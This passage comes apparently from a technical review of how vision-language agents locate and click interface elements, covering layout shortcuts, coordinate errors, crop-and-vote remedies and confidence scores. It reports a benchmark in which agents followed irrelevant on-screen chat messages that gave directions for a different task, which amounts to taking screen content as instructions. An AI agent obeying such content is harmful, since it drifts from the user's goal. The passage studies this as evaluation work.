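Marks can even lower a model's score. On questions about the first or second item in a list, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81% without marks and 32 points lower with them. An agent in ordinary use would also have to choose among many more than two marks, and another program would have to place them.

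Step-by-step reasoning barely helped. A prompt that named the relation and asked for reasoning before the click raised accuracy by 0.5 points, which is well within chance. The model often named the right relation but then gave the wrong coordinates. Jahin and Parvez tested this only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model such as GPT-5.

### Expecting an element in its usual place

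Many windows have their X at the top right, and many pages have a search bar near the top. A model trained on thousands of such screens can learn to click there without checking. The simplest test is to take the screen away. Jahin and Parvez ran three versions of this test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 22.0% with the proper screenshots:

- **Blank image:** 6.5%
- **Screenshot from another item with the same relation:** 14.8%
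- **Heavily blurred screenshot:** 16.7%

The 6.5% must come from the wording of the instruction and expectations about where elements are, because there was nothing to look at. It is probably well above chance, since the typical target covers 1.3% of a computer-drawn screen and 0.05% of a real one.

The model kept two thirds of its accuracy when it was given the wrong screenshot. Jahin and Parvez treat the drop as a sign that the model uses the image, and it does, but the remaining accuracy may come partly from the screens' shared layout. The computer-drawn screens all have a toolbar at the top, a list on the left and tiles in the middle, so the target may often have been in roughly the same place on the wrong screen. More than half of the model's correct answers (about 115 of 219) were to questions about items in a list, where a shared layout would help most.

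With blurred screenshots, the model scored only about two points higher than with the wrong screenshot, so the blurred images may have given it little information about the particular screen. That would make the result weaker evidence for Jahin and Parvez's conclusion that the model relies more on general layout than on reading text.

Jahin and Parvez also found a preference for the left. Fifteen of the 19 models did better on "left of" than on "right of", with an average gap of 17 points across all 19. Clicks landed on one of the candidates 2.7 times as often when the target was the left one. They hypothesize that the models may have learned to look left because Western interfaces put many of their main controls there. Mirrored screenshots or right-to-left interfaces in Arabic or Hebrew would test this.

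Jandial and colleagues ran an experiment close to a test with moved elements, though for another purpose. They shrank each screenshot into a window on top of a desktop background, which put the target in a new place. All 12 models made more errors. Operator's error rate rose from 13.5% to 33.1% and UGround's from 22.6% to 39.9%. But the targets were also smaller and had more clutter around them, and either change could explain the extra errors.

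Another version cropped the screenshot closely around the target, which made the target larger but took it out of its usual place on the screen. Eight of the 12 models still did worse. Target size is a less likely explanation for this drop, though the crop may also have removed landmarks that the instruction mentions.

In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on screens with irrelevant content. When a pop-up appeared, the specialist model SeeClick often clicked the top right corner of the screen instead of the X on the pop-up. On search pages, it often clicked the search bar. 91.2% of its answers to pop-ups matched none of the available options. When the researchers gave it a list of those options, it chose correctly 78.3% of the time, so it could often identify the right action but not where to click. Ma and colleagues call these clicks a shortcut, but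 they didn't move the X to see whether the clicks followed it, so this explanation is also an inference.

### Preferring familiar icons

A gear icon means "settings" in so many programs that a model can learn this as a fixed rule. It would then choose the wrong element in a program where the gear opens something else. Meng and colleagues make the related point that identical buttons can do different things depending on where they appear.

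This shortcut has the least evidence of the four. Jahin and Parvez suggest replacing icons with similar-looking ones that have a different meaning, without changing the text or positions, but they didn't run this test either. Without it, the claim that models prefer familiar icons is an inference from how models learn. Xu and colleagues' attention-based method located far fewer icons than text targets on mobile screens, but that shows only that icons can be difficult, not that a model picks a familiar icon over the right one.

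The shortcut is also harder to define than the others. If a gear icon has no label, a person looking at the screenshot can rely only on convention, so clicking the gear is the right decision even if it opens developer tools. The choice is an error only when something on the screen contradicts the convention, such as a label or a second icon that fits the instruction better, so a fair test has to include such evidence.

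### Following salient content

Pop-ups, advertisements and highlighted buttons exist to attract attention, and they may attract an agent's too. Ma and colleagues built 1,198 screens with content that has nothing to do with the user's goal but isn't an attack. They tested ten models, the newest of them from 2024, and counted an action as distracted if it followed this content instead of the goal. Their four situations were:

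- **Pop-up (662 screens):** a box asks the user to do something else, and the agent should close it or decline.
- **Search (250):** one of the results is fake.
- **Recommendations (176):** one of the products is invented and made to look appealing.
- **Chat (110):** messages on the screen explain how to do a different task.

The table gives the share of distracted actions for four of the models. The second column gives the share of available actions that count as distractions, which is roughly how often a model choosing at random would be distracted.

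| Situation | Random choice (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4V (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | GLM-4V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 57.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 59.1 |
| Search | 18.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 36.4 |
| Recommendations | 25.0 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 21.6 | 18.8 |
| Chat | 4.4 | 19.1 | 34.6 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

GLM-4V followed 59.1% of the pop-ups, but a model choosing at random would follow about as many. The clearest evidence that distractions influence the models' choices comes from the chat results, where GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Claude followed the irrelevant messages four to eight times as often as a random choice would. These messages gave explicit directions, so the models may have followed them as instructions rather than because they stood out.

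Some of the errors in the other situations are debatable, because a model can't always tell from a screenshot that a product or a search result is fake. The invented products, for example, were on a page of goods similar to the one the user wanted.

Listing the available actions in the prompt seemed to increase distraction. On pop-ups, GPT-4o's share of distracted actions rose from 6.5% to 26.0%, and its share of correct actions fell from 86.6% to 73.0%. Ma and colleagues conclude that helping a model perceive the screen doesn't protect it from distractions. However, a worked example in their prompt may also explain the result. The goal in the example is to look at reviews of the Tesla Model S, and the listed actions include a cross for closing the pop-up, but the sample answer clicks "Apple iPhone 11". A model that copied the example would follow the distraction.

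When GPT-4o had to list the clickable elements itself, its share of correct actions on pop-ups fell from 86.6% to 38.3%. It often skipped the pop-up and chose an element on the page behind it that was related to the goal and visible, but not clickable. This is closer to word matching than to distraction, because the model chose the element for its connection with the goal and ignored whether it could be used.

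Ma and colleagues show that models sometimes follow competing content, but not that salience is the reason. They don't report results for the same screens without the distractions, and they didn't vary the size or colour of the distracting element while keeping its text the same.

### When is a shortcut sensible?

People rely on the same conventions, and an agent that ignored them would do worse on ordinary screens. They become a problem when the agent follows them even though the screen contradicts them.

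Suppose the X that closes a window has been at the top right in 19 of every 20 windows an agent has encountered, and at the top left in the other one. Before the agent looks at the screen, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the top right. If the screenshot is blurry, and what the agent can make out is five times as likely if the X is at the top left, the odds are still 19 to 5, or nearly 4 to 1, in favour of the top right. Clicking there is reasonable, although it will sometimes be wrong. If the screenshot is sharp, and what the agent sees is a thousand times as likely if the X is at the top left, the odds become about 53 to 1 in favour of the top left. An agent that still clicks the top right is using a bad shortcut, because it is following the usual position despite much stronger evidence on the screen.

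The cues also differ in reliability. Labels and positions usually help users, because designers want people to find things. Salience is less reliable, because the page's owner decides what stands out and may not want what the user wants. For example, the big coloured button on a cookie notice is often "Accept all".

Tests therefore need separate scores for ordinary screens and screens that break a convention. A model that scores 95% on ordinary screens and 10% on the others relies too heavily on the convention. A model that scores 93% and 90% has probably learned when to ignore it, but could still rank below the first model on a combined score if most of the test screens are ordinary.

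## When is a wrong click only a misplaced coordinate?

Some wrong clicks happen because the model picks the right element but writes the wrong coordinates, not because it takes a shortcut or the button is missing. GPT-5, for example, followed spatial instructions far better when it could answer with a numbered mark instead of coordinates.

A model that recognizes the gear as the settings icon but clicks a few pixels away from it may only need a sharper screenshot. That won't help much if the model mistakes a wrench icon for the settings icon. Both errors can put the click in the same place, so its location alone is not always enough to tell which one occurred.

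### How far off are the wrong clicks?

Tao and colleagues ran ShowUI-2B, a small open model from 2024, on the original ScreenSpot benchmark and measured how far its clicks landed from the target's box.

| Distance from the click to the target's box | Share of items (%) |
|---|---|
| Inside the box | 75.9 |
| Less than 0.05 | 84.5 |
| Less than 0.10 | 87.4 |
| Less than 0.20 | 90.9 |
| Less than 0.30 | 93.9 |

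Each row includes the rows above it. Of the 24.1% of clicks that missed, a little over a third landed within 0.05 of the box, and about a quarter landed at least 0.30 away.

The model may have recognised fewer than 84.5% of the targets, because a click within 0.05 of the target can still be on the wrong element. ShowUI's coordinates run from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is presumably a twentieth of the screen, or 96 pixels across a 1,920-pixel-wide screen. In the earlier example, the middle of the wrench is only 60 pixels from the gear's box, so a model that chose the wrench would count as close.

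Tao and colleagues' experiment with icons on a Windows wallpaper is more informative, because they knew where every icon was. They picked symbols that are easy to recognise but rare in ordinary software, such as a lightbulb, and gave ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B instructions such as "find the red cursor". About 59% of the clicks hit the target. Roughly a fifth landed just outside it, another fifth landed on or near a different icon, and 1.4% landed near no icon.

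By this count, about half of the errors were near misses, although that share depends on the unreported distance threshold. On a wallpaper with scattered icons, a random click would rarely land right beside the target, so the model probably picked the right icon in most of these near misses.

### How can a model find an element and still miss it?

The clearest demonstration comes from a test in which the target was the only thing on the screen to click. *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Neo, Zheng and colleagues, tested whether UI-TARS-1.5-7B could click a coloured square on a plain grey image. Each image was 476 pixels wide and high, and the square exactly filled one 28-pixel patch. The model hit the square in only 413 of 1,445 images (28.6%) and clicked exactly one patch too low in 837 (57.9%).

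The researchers also trained probes, simple models that read information out of a network's internal vectors. In the middle layers, the probes located the square with an average error of less than 10 pixels, accurate enough to hit it. So the network contained the right position but still produced the wrong digits. This doesn't show where the error arises, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

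Neo and colleagues suggest that the model learned to click low because clickable elements on real screens often sit below the feature that stands out. If they are right, a shortcut caused these misplaced clicks. They haven't tested the idea or checked whether the same error occurs on real interfaces.

Small targets are another problem on real screens. *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average target in ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screen. On a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, that is the area of a square about 76 pixels wide, and many icons are smaller.

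A model that accepts images at most 1,344 pixels wide has to shrink a screenshot of that screen, which reduces a 40-pixel-wide icon to 14 pixels, the width of a single patch in MiniCPM. If the predicted click is one patch to the left or right of the icon's centre, it lands 40 pixels from the centre on the real screen, 20 pixels outside the icon.

The model also has to write the position as digits. The centre of the icon is at 2960, and this is what happens when one digit is wrong by one:

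| Wrong digit | Coordinate written | Distance moved (pixels) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 2961 | 1 | Hit |
| Third | 2970 | 10 | Hit |
| Second | 2860 | 100 | 80 pixels outside the icon |
| First | 1960 | 1,000 | 980 pixels outside the icon |

The model writes a coordinate's digits from left to right and can't correct them afterwards. If it starts a four-digit x-coordinate with 1, the click can land no further right than 1999, which is 941 pixels short of the icon at 2940.

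Ordinary training on example answers ignores these distances. It rewards the model for giving the correct next digit a high probability and treats every other digit as equally wrong. *BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) gives the example of a target at 789. The answer 189 has only one wrong digit but is 600 pixels away, while 801 has three wrong digits and is 12 pixels away. Reinforcement learning that rewards clicks inside the box takes position into account. Dedicated coordinate tokens like GroundAnything's avoid separate digits, but adjacent tokens are 3.84 pixels apart on this screen.

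Tao and colleagues (2026) suggest another possible cause, involving a vision-language model's positional encodings. These signals indicate where in the image each patch came from. When the researchers shuffled them in two Qwen2.5-VL models, the answers clustered around a few points instead of scattering. The answers to four different tasks all had a horizontal coordinate of 1024. The researchers also found such answers without shuffling, as when the model answered (1024, 512) for a ScreenSpot-Pro target at (659, 857).

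Tao and colleagues argue that large screenshots weaken the positional signals, so the model falls back on the numbers it produces most readily. Their correction identifies the digits the model favours when the positions are shuffled, and makes it less likely to write them. This raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 11.6% to 13.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 18.5% to 19.1% for the 7-billion one. The bias therefore probably explains only a small part of the errors, though the correction may not remove all of it.

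### What does a 28-pixel border change?

If a model places its clicks unreliably, a trivial change to the screenshot should move them. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MVP* by adding a 28-pixel border to each ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot and rerunning GTA1-7B, an open model from 2025. The predicted position moved by 193 pixels on average, and moved more on large screenshots and for small targets.

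The average may misrepresent a typical click. If 15% of the clicks jumped by 1,200 pixels and the rest moved by 15, the average would also be about 193.

The border turned 7.3% of the items from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right, so overall accuracy hardly changed from the original 49.8%. But 57.5% of the items were right in at least one of the two attempts. The researchers conclude that a wrong prediction doesn't mean the model is unable to locate the target.

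That is fair for the items that changed, but about 85% of the original errors remained errors with the border. Even the changes may not be matters of aim. If a model can't distinguish the gear from the wrench and effectively picks one at random each time, it will be right at least once in two attempts on three quarters of the items. A click that jumps hundreds of pixels may well have moved from one candidate to another.

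### How many errors are only errors of position?

BAMI's authors tried to separate poor aim from confusion between elements. They hid random parts of a screenshot, had the model answer again, repeated this 300 times and mapped where the answers gathered. They did this for 50 errors that TianXi-Action-7B, an open model from 2025, made on ScreenSpot-Pro, and sorted them as follows:

- **Ambiguity (27 errors, or 54%):** a similar element or a misleading meaning drew the model away from the target.
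- **Precision (10 errors, or 20%):** the model found the target but clicked beside it.
- **Knowledge gap (7 errors, or 14%):** the model didn't recognise the target.
- **Other (6 errors, or 12%):** the error fitted none of these patterns.

Fifty errors is a small sample, and sorting heat maps takes some judgement. The true share of precision errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Even 33% would be a minority, although the benchmark's tiny targets should produce many near misses.

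This counts against the strongest version of the claim that models only need to click more accurately. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* (2026) argues that models already understand target elements well enough but lack stable focus on cluttered, high-resolution screens. Clutter could also make a model waver between similar elements, so the two findings may overlap, but a model that ends up on the wrong element has still made more than a coordinate error.

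Zhang and colleagues attribute the ambiguity errors to digit-by-digit training, which is the weakest part of their argument. A wrong leading digit should send the click to an arbitrary spot hundreds of pixels away, where there is no reason to expect an element that resembles the target.

All of these error counts come from small open models. The mix of causes could be quite different for GPT-6 Astra, which misses far fewer targets on ScreenSpot-Pro.

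### Cropping around the first guess

A simple remedy is to run the model twice. It first predicts a click position on the full screenshot. A program then crops the region around that position, and the model predicts again on the crop. The program converts the second prediction back to full-screen coordinates.

In Tao and colleagues' 2025 version, the crop keeps 80% of each side. For a screen of width *W*, a first guess at *x* and a crop that keeps a share α of the width,

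left edge of the crop = min(max(*x* − α*W* ÷ 2, 0), *W* − α*W*).

The minimum and maximum keep the crop within the screen. On the 3,840-pixel screen, the crop is 3,072 pixels wide. A first guess at 2900 misses the 40-pixel icon and produces a crop from 768 to 3840. When the model shrinks this crop to 1,344 pixels, the icon is 17.5 pixels wide instead of 14.

Tao and colleagues report that cropping raised ShowUI-2B's accuracy on ScreenSpot from 75.1% to 79.0%, but their detailed results support a smaller gain. The 75.1% is an unweighted average of six scores, for text and icons on desktop, mobile and web screens, while the 79.0% seems to be an average weighted toward larger groups. The unweighted average after cropping is 77.5%, a gain of about 2.4 points. Calculated the same way, UGround-V1-2B's gain is less than half a point instead of the published 1.4.

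Most of ShowUI's gain came from text on desktop screens, where accuracy rose from 76.3% to 88.6%. Its accuracy on mobile icons fell from 75.5% to 72.9%, and UGround's fell from 72.0% to 66.4%.

Tighter crops improve accuracy more on large screens. BAMI crops to between 50% and 70% of the image's size, and this step alone raised TianXi-Action-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 51.9% to 55.2%. Crops below 40% were less effective, apparently because they removed useful context.

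BAMI also has a remedy for ambiguity. After the model answers, a program hides that part of the screen and the model answers again, which produces two or three different candidates. A second model then chooses among them. With GPT-5 choosing, this remedy alone raised accuracy to 54.3%, and both remedies together raised it to 57.8%. Some of that gain comes from GPT-5's knowledge, although a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did nearly as well (56.2%).

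If the 50 sorted errors are representative, precision errors lowered TianXi's score on this benchmark by about 10 percentage points, and ambiguity errors lowered it by about 26. Cropping raised the score by 3.3 points and choosing among candidates raised it by 2.4, so most of the confusion between elements remained even with GPT-5's help.

Cropping also removes distractions, so a gain from it may not come from sharper detail. *PREVIEW* (Hou and Xu, 2026) separates the two effects. A small helper model guesses the target's position, and a program crops the screen to the surrounding 12.5% of its area and doubles the crop's width and height. The main model then clicks on the enlarged view. This raised Qwen3-VL-2B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 43.1% to 56.9%.

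Enlarging the same crop raised scores by 6.5 to 10.8 points on three benchmarks. An enlarged small crop also beat an ordinary crop of twice the area, although both gave the model the same number of image tokens. This is good evidence that coarse patches are part of the problem, because the enlarged crop's only advantage was that it spread the target over more patches.

### Combining several views

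MVP collects several answers. It finds the 100 patches that receive the most attention as the model writes the comma between its two coordinates. It cuts a region of 1,280 by 720 pixels around each patch, keeps the four that contain the most of these patches, and doubles their width and height. The model answers once for each of the four regions and once for the full screenshot. A program then groups answers that lie within about 14 pixels of each other and clicks the centre of the largest group.

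Suppose the five horizontal coordinates for the 40-pixel icon are 2955, 2962, 2966, 1960 and 3410. Their average, about 2851, misses the icon, but the average of the three that are close together, 2961, hits it. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared ways of combining GTA1-7B's answers on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One answer from the full screenshot | 49.8 |
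| Average of all answers | 46.6 |
| One answer picked at random | 55.7 |
| Largest group, using screenshots with borders | 57.3 |
| Largest group, using enlarged crops | 61.7 |

The bordered screenshots add 7.5 points without enlarging anything, so that gain comes from agreement between repeated answers. The enlarged crops add another 4.4 points. Qwen3-VL-32B improved even more with the full method, from 55.3% to 74.0%.

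GTA1-7B improved only from 67.5% to 68.7% on OSWorld-G, whose screenshots are smaller. This is consistent with the view that the method mainly fixes problems caused by large screens.

### What a closer look can't repair

Zooming in for a second guess helps only if the crop around the first guess contains the target. Suppose a wrong leading digit puts the first guess at 1960 instead of 2960 on the 3,840-pixel screen. A crop of 12.5% of the area, centred on that guess, runs from about 1281 to 2639 and leaves out the icon at 2940, so the model can't click it however sharp the enlarged picture is. Tao and colleagues' larger crop would still include the icon but would hardly enlarge it.

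In PREVIEW, the helper's guess hit the target on 53.83% of ScreenSpot-Pro items, and the crop around the guess contained the target's centre on 80.14%. So on about a quarter of the items, the guess was wrong but close enough that a second look at the crop could help. On about a fifth, the crop left out the target's centre, so the main model had little chance of finding the target.

On easier screens, enlarging the view can do more harm than good. It lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 from 94.0% to 86.2%, because the model already got most answers right and the enlarged view could spoil far more answers than it could fix. The helper was trained only on data from desktop programs, which may have made its crops of phone screens worse.

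A crop can also contain the target and still fail to correct the choice. Suppose the model clicks a wrench icon instead of the gear beside it, which opens the settings. A crop around the wrench enlarges both icons, which helps if the model confused them because they were blurry, but not if it associates the wrench with the wrong function. In one of Hou and Xu's cases, the model confused an "Edit" button with the drop-down arrow beside it, and a closer view didn't help. It chose correctly only after the helper described what the arrow does.

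But inaccurate help can introduce errors. Hou and Xu also drew a red circle at the helper's guess and usually added a description. These hints corrected 71.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors when the circle was inside the target, but turned 57.8% of its correct clicks into wrong ones when the circle was outside.

Voting has a similar weakness. MVP relies on right answers clustering and wrong ones scattering, but it also reports that answers from different views repeatedly landed on a few fixed positions. If a model picks the wrench in three views and the gear in two, the vote selects the wrench even if the gear is correct. With four views, at least one answer was right on 70.2% of the items, but the largest group was right on only 61.7%. With ten views, those figures were 73.0% and 60.6%, so the extra views made a right answer more likely to appear but did not help the vote select it.

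None of these methods helps when the requested element isn't on the screen, and cropping the screenshot may make the model more likely to click anyway. On OSWorld-G's 54 infeasible requests, Qwen3-VL-4B refused six with the full screenshot and two with PREVIEW's crops and hints. These counts are small, but a model that receives only an eighth of the screen can't check whether the button is elsewhere.

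## Does a model's confidence reveal a bad click?

An agent that could tell when a click was likely to be wrong could look again, ask the user or refuse. The rule for when clicking is worthwhile also depends on an estimate of the chance that the click will hit its target.

Researchers have tried three sources of confidence:

- **Digit probabilities:** As a model writes a coordinate, it gives every possible digit a probability. Software can read these probabilities if it has access to the model's internals.
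- **The model's own statement:** A prompt asks the model how sure it is, for instance on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Agreement:** The model answers the same request several times with some randomness, and a program checks how close together the clicks land.

A confidence score is calibrated if clicks with a confidence of 80% are correct 80% of the time. An uncalibrated score can still be useful if correct clicks tend to score higher than wrong ones. Such a score is enough to pick out the clicks most likely to be wrong, but not to calculate whether a click is worth the risk.

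### How well does the Peak Sharpness Score separate clicks?

In their 2025 paper on types of wrong clicks, Tao and colleagues proposed the Peak Sharpness Score (PSS), which is based on digit probabilities. Digits have an order, so a model that outputs 7 should also assign fairly high probability to 6 and 8. If the second most likely digit is 2, the model's probability may be split between two different parts of the screen. PSS is meant to be high when the probabilities form a single sharp peak. Tao and colleagues apply it to the digits that matter most, such as the 7 and the 2 in the answer [0.71, 0.23].

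These are the average scores on ScreenSpot. The CogAgent figures come from the version that Tao and colleagues published in November 2025.

| Model | Correct clicks | Near misses | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| CogAgent-9B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Tao and colleagues found no significant difference in score between correct clicks and near misses, which fits the idea that a near miss is a small position error. Other errors scored significantly lower. But a significant difference between averages doesn't mean the score can classify individual clicks. For ShowUI, the standard deviations are 0.33 for correct clicks and near misses and 0.31 for other errors, all larger than the 0.19 gap between the highest and lowest averages. The published version omits the standard deviations, although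 the table's caption still mentions them.

If the confidence scores roughly follow bell curves, a random correct click by ShowUI scores higher than a random "other" error about 66% of the time and higher than a random near miss 54% of the time. Chance would be 50%. UGround's correct clicks outscore its "other" errors about 76% of the time, while Qwen2-VL is close to chance.

Suppose a program stops every ShowUI click with a score below 0.5. The table below applies the same approximation to 1,000 clicks, using ShowUI's error rates on ScreenSpot. A miss within 0.05 of the target counts as a near miss.

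| Kind of click | Total | Let through | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 759 | 461 | 298 |
| Near miss | 86 | 47 | 39 |
| Other error | 155 | 58 | 97 |

Accuracy among the clicks that go through rises from 75.9% to about 81%, but the program stops 298 correct clicks to prevent 136 wrong ones. A threshold high enough to stop 90% of the other errors would also stop nearly three quarters of the correct clicks. The exact counts would differ because PSS runs only from 0 to 1 and can't follow a perfect bell curve.

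Cropping the screenshot also changes the scores. UGround's average score rose from 0.52 to 0.66 for correct clicks and from 0.25 to 0.46 for other errors, so a threshold chosen on full screenshots would accept many more errors on crops.

### What does the formula measure?

Let *v*₀ to *v*₉ be the model's values for the ten digits, *p* the digit with the highest value, and *m* that value. The paper calls the values logits, which are a model's raw scores, but the published averages suggest that they are probabilities. When *p* is between 1 and 8, the formula takes the average slope from digit 0 up to the peak and from the peak down to digit 9:

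left slope = (*v*ₚ − *v*₀) ÷ *p*

right slope = (*v*₉ − *v*ₚ) ÷ (9 − *p*)

The paper writes each slope as an average of the steps between neighbouring digits. But those steps add up to the difference between the two ends, so everything in between cancels. The formula then weights the size of each slope by the number of steps on its side, which removes the divisions by *p* and 9 − *p* as well. After multiplying by 4.5 and by *m*, as the paper does, the result is

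PSS = *m*² − *m* × (*v*₀ + *v*₉) ÷ 2.

The score depends only on the peak and the values for digits 0 and 9, so it doesn't reflect whether the second choice is next to the peak.

Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6, and 6 and 8 a probability of 0.2 each. Its PSS is 0.6² = 0.36. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 2 a probability of 0.4, the PSS is also 0.36. In the second case, the model splits its probability between places half a screen apart, which is what the score was meant to detect. The average distance from the chosen digit would separate the two cases, because it is 0.4 steps in the first and 2 in the second.

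The formula has another problem when the peak is at 0 or 9. It then becomes

PSS = 2 × *m* × |*v*₉ − *v*₀| ÷ 9,

which can't exceed 2 ÷ 9, or 0.22. The gear icon from the earlier example is at about (0.97, 0.04), so its two main digits are 9 and 0. A model that is completely certain of both digits still scores 0.22 on each, less than ShowUI's average for other errors. Many menus, toolbars and close buttons are in the same outer tenth of the screen.

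The published version has the same formula, so both problems remain. The researchers' code may compute the score differently, but the score as printed is mostly the square of the highest probability. That value can still carry some information about errors, which would explain the differences in the averages.

The published version also compares PSS with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when one digit is certain and about 2.30 when all ten are equally likely. Tao and colleagues report average entropies of 2.25 for ShowUI's correct clicks, 2.26 for near misses and 2.27 for other errors, and conclude that PSS is more informative. But an average entropy of 2.25 means that the ten digits were almost equally likely, which is incompatible with an average PSS of 0.59. The researchers may have mistakenly applied the conversion from scores to probabilities twice, which would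 give even a completely certain digit an entropy of 2.23. If that is what happened, the comparison provides little evidence about how useful entropy is.

### Which digits matter most?

Entropy did much better in a later comparison. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, tested 13 confidence signals on three open models, using ScreenSpot-Pro. Their own signal, PACE, weights the entropy of each digit by its place value, because an error in the hundreds digit moves the click much further than an error in the units digit. For a three-digit coordinate with entropies *H*₁, *H*₂ and *H*₃,

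uncertainty = (100 × *H*₁ + 10 × *H*₂ + *H*₃) ÷ 111.

Two clicks by EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata illustrate the effect of weighting each coordinate digit's entropy by its place value. On the correct click, the model put most of its probability on one hundreds digit (entropy 0.19) but spread it almost evenly across the units digits (2.29). On the wrong click, the pattern was reversed (2.06 for the hundreds digit and 0.27 for the units digit). A plain average of the entropies makes the correct click look more uncertain, at 1.41 against 0.92. With the weights, the correct click scores 0.35 and the wrong one 1.90.

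The table shows AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen correct click got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates itself from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Probability the model gives to "this click is correct" | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
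| Gap between the top two digits | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.824 |
| Plain entropy of the digits | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

Li and colleagues label the fourth row as PSS, but the printed PSS formula doesn't calculate that gap. The gap is 0.4 in the example with 6, 7 and 8 and 0.2 in the example with 2 and 7, so it does flag the second case. Their results therefore don't show that the original score works.

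PACE improves only slightly on plain entropy, and most of its advantage over the other signals comes from using only the coordinate digits. Average confidence over the whole answer also counts brackets and other tokens that are easy to predict. For MAI-UI-8B, that average was nearly the same on ScreenSpot-Pro (93.9%) and ScreenSpot-V2 (95.2%), although the model's accuracy was 49.4% on the first and 94.5% on the second.

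Entropy also doesn't account for how far apart the digits are. The harmless uncertainty between 6, 7 and 8 has an entropy of 0.95, while the serious uncertainty between 2 and 7 has 0.67, so entropy ranks the harmless case as worse. PACE has the same problem within each digit. It can also raise a false alarm when a model is uncertain between 699 and 700, because the hundreds digits differ even though the coordinates are only 1 apart.

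PACE works better for some models than for others. On ScreenSpot-V2, its AUROC was 0.837 for UGround-V1-2B but only 0.596 for MAI-UI-8B. Li and colleagues present PACE as a way to rank clicks and don't claim that it gives calibrated probabilities.

### Can a model say how sure it is?

In that comparison, all three models tended to rate their wrong clicks higher than their right ones. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *HyperClick*, had already found that digit probabilities and self-reported confidence were higher than accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. They asked models to report their confidence as a number from 0 to 1, then trained their own model, HyperClick, to report it more accurately.

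The training uses reinforcement learning on about 30,000 examples. The model earns 1 point for a click inside the target's box, plus up to 1 point for stating a suitable confidence:

confidence reward = 1 − (stated confidence − target confidence)².

The squared difference is the Brier score, a measure of how good a probability forecast is. The target confidence is 0 for a click outside the box. Inside the box, it is 1 at the centre and falls towards the edges:

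target confidence = exp(−½ × [(d*x* ÷ σₓ)² + (d*y* ÷ σᵧ)²]).

Here, d*x* and d*y* are the distances from the centre, and σₓ and σᵧ are a quarter of the box's width and height. The gear's box is 40 pixels on each side, so σₓ and σᵧ are both 10. If the model clicks the centre and states a confidence of 0.9, the confidence reward is 0.99. If it clicks four pixels outside the box, the reward is only 0.19 for a stated confidence of 0.9, but 0.99 for a stated confidence of 0.1. The model can therefore get almost the full confidence reward for a click that misses, as long as it states low confidence, although a correct click still earns more in total.

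Zhang and colleagues then checked how often clicks were right when the stated confidence was above a threshold.

| Model | All clicks right (%) | Right at confidence 0.5 or more (%) | Right at confidence 0.95 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5 | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.2 | 37.6 | 40.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 38.3 | 29.5 | 30.0 |
| HyperClick-3B | 41.3 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
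| HyperClick-7B | 48.2 | 61.3 | 78.7 |

For the first four models, high stated confidence is a poor predictor of a correct click. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was wrong about 60% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 0.95. HyperClick's stated confidence is a much better predictor, so training can evidently help a model predict its own errors.

HyperClick-7B was wrong on more than a fifth of the clicks to which it gave a confidence of 0.95 or more. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of them, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling the result well calibrated. The training target makes the calibration worse. It assigns a confidence of about 0.20 to a click two pixels inside the gear's right edge, even though that click opens the settings just as well as one in the centre. A model that had learned these targets perfectly would therefore understate its chance of a hit.

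Using 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss would reward the model for stating its true chance of a hit. Zhang and colleagues trained a version this way, but they compared only its accuracy with that of the final version (47.7% against 48.2%), not its calibration. The difference in accuracy is about eight of the 1,581 items.

They also don't report how many clicks pass each threshold. HyperClick-7B could have stated a confidence of 0.95 or more on at most 61% of items, because a higher share would imply more correct clicks than it made in total. The true share could be much lower, and a model that is rarely confident isn't much help to a user.

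Zhang and colleagues had HyperClick rate the same click repeatedly and found that the ratings had an average variance of about 0.02. That is a standard deviation of about 0.14, enough to move a rating from 0.95 to 0.81, although they describe the variance as very low.

Small GUI models may be unusually bad at estimating their own accuracy. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a test in which 90% of the answers in the top tenth by self-reported confidence were correct, but it covers reasoning and agent tasks such as programming, not clicks.

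### Does agreement between answers help?

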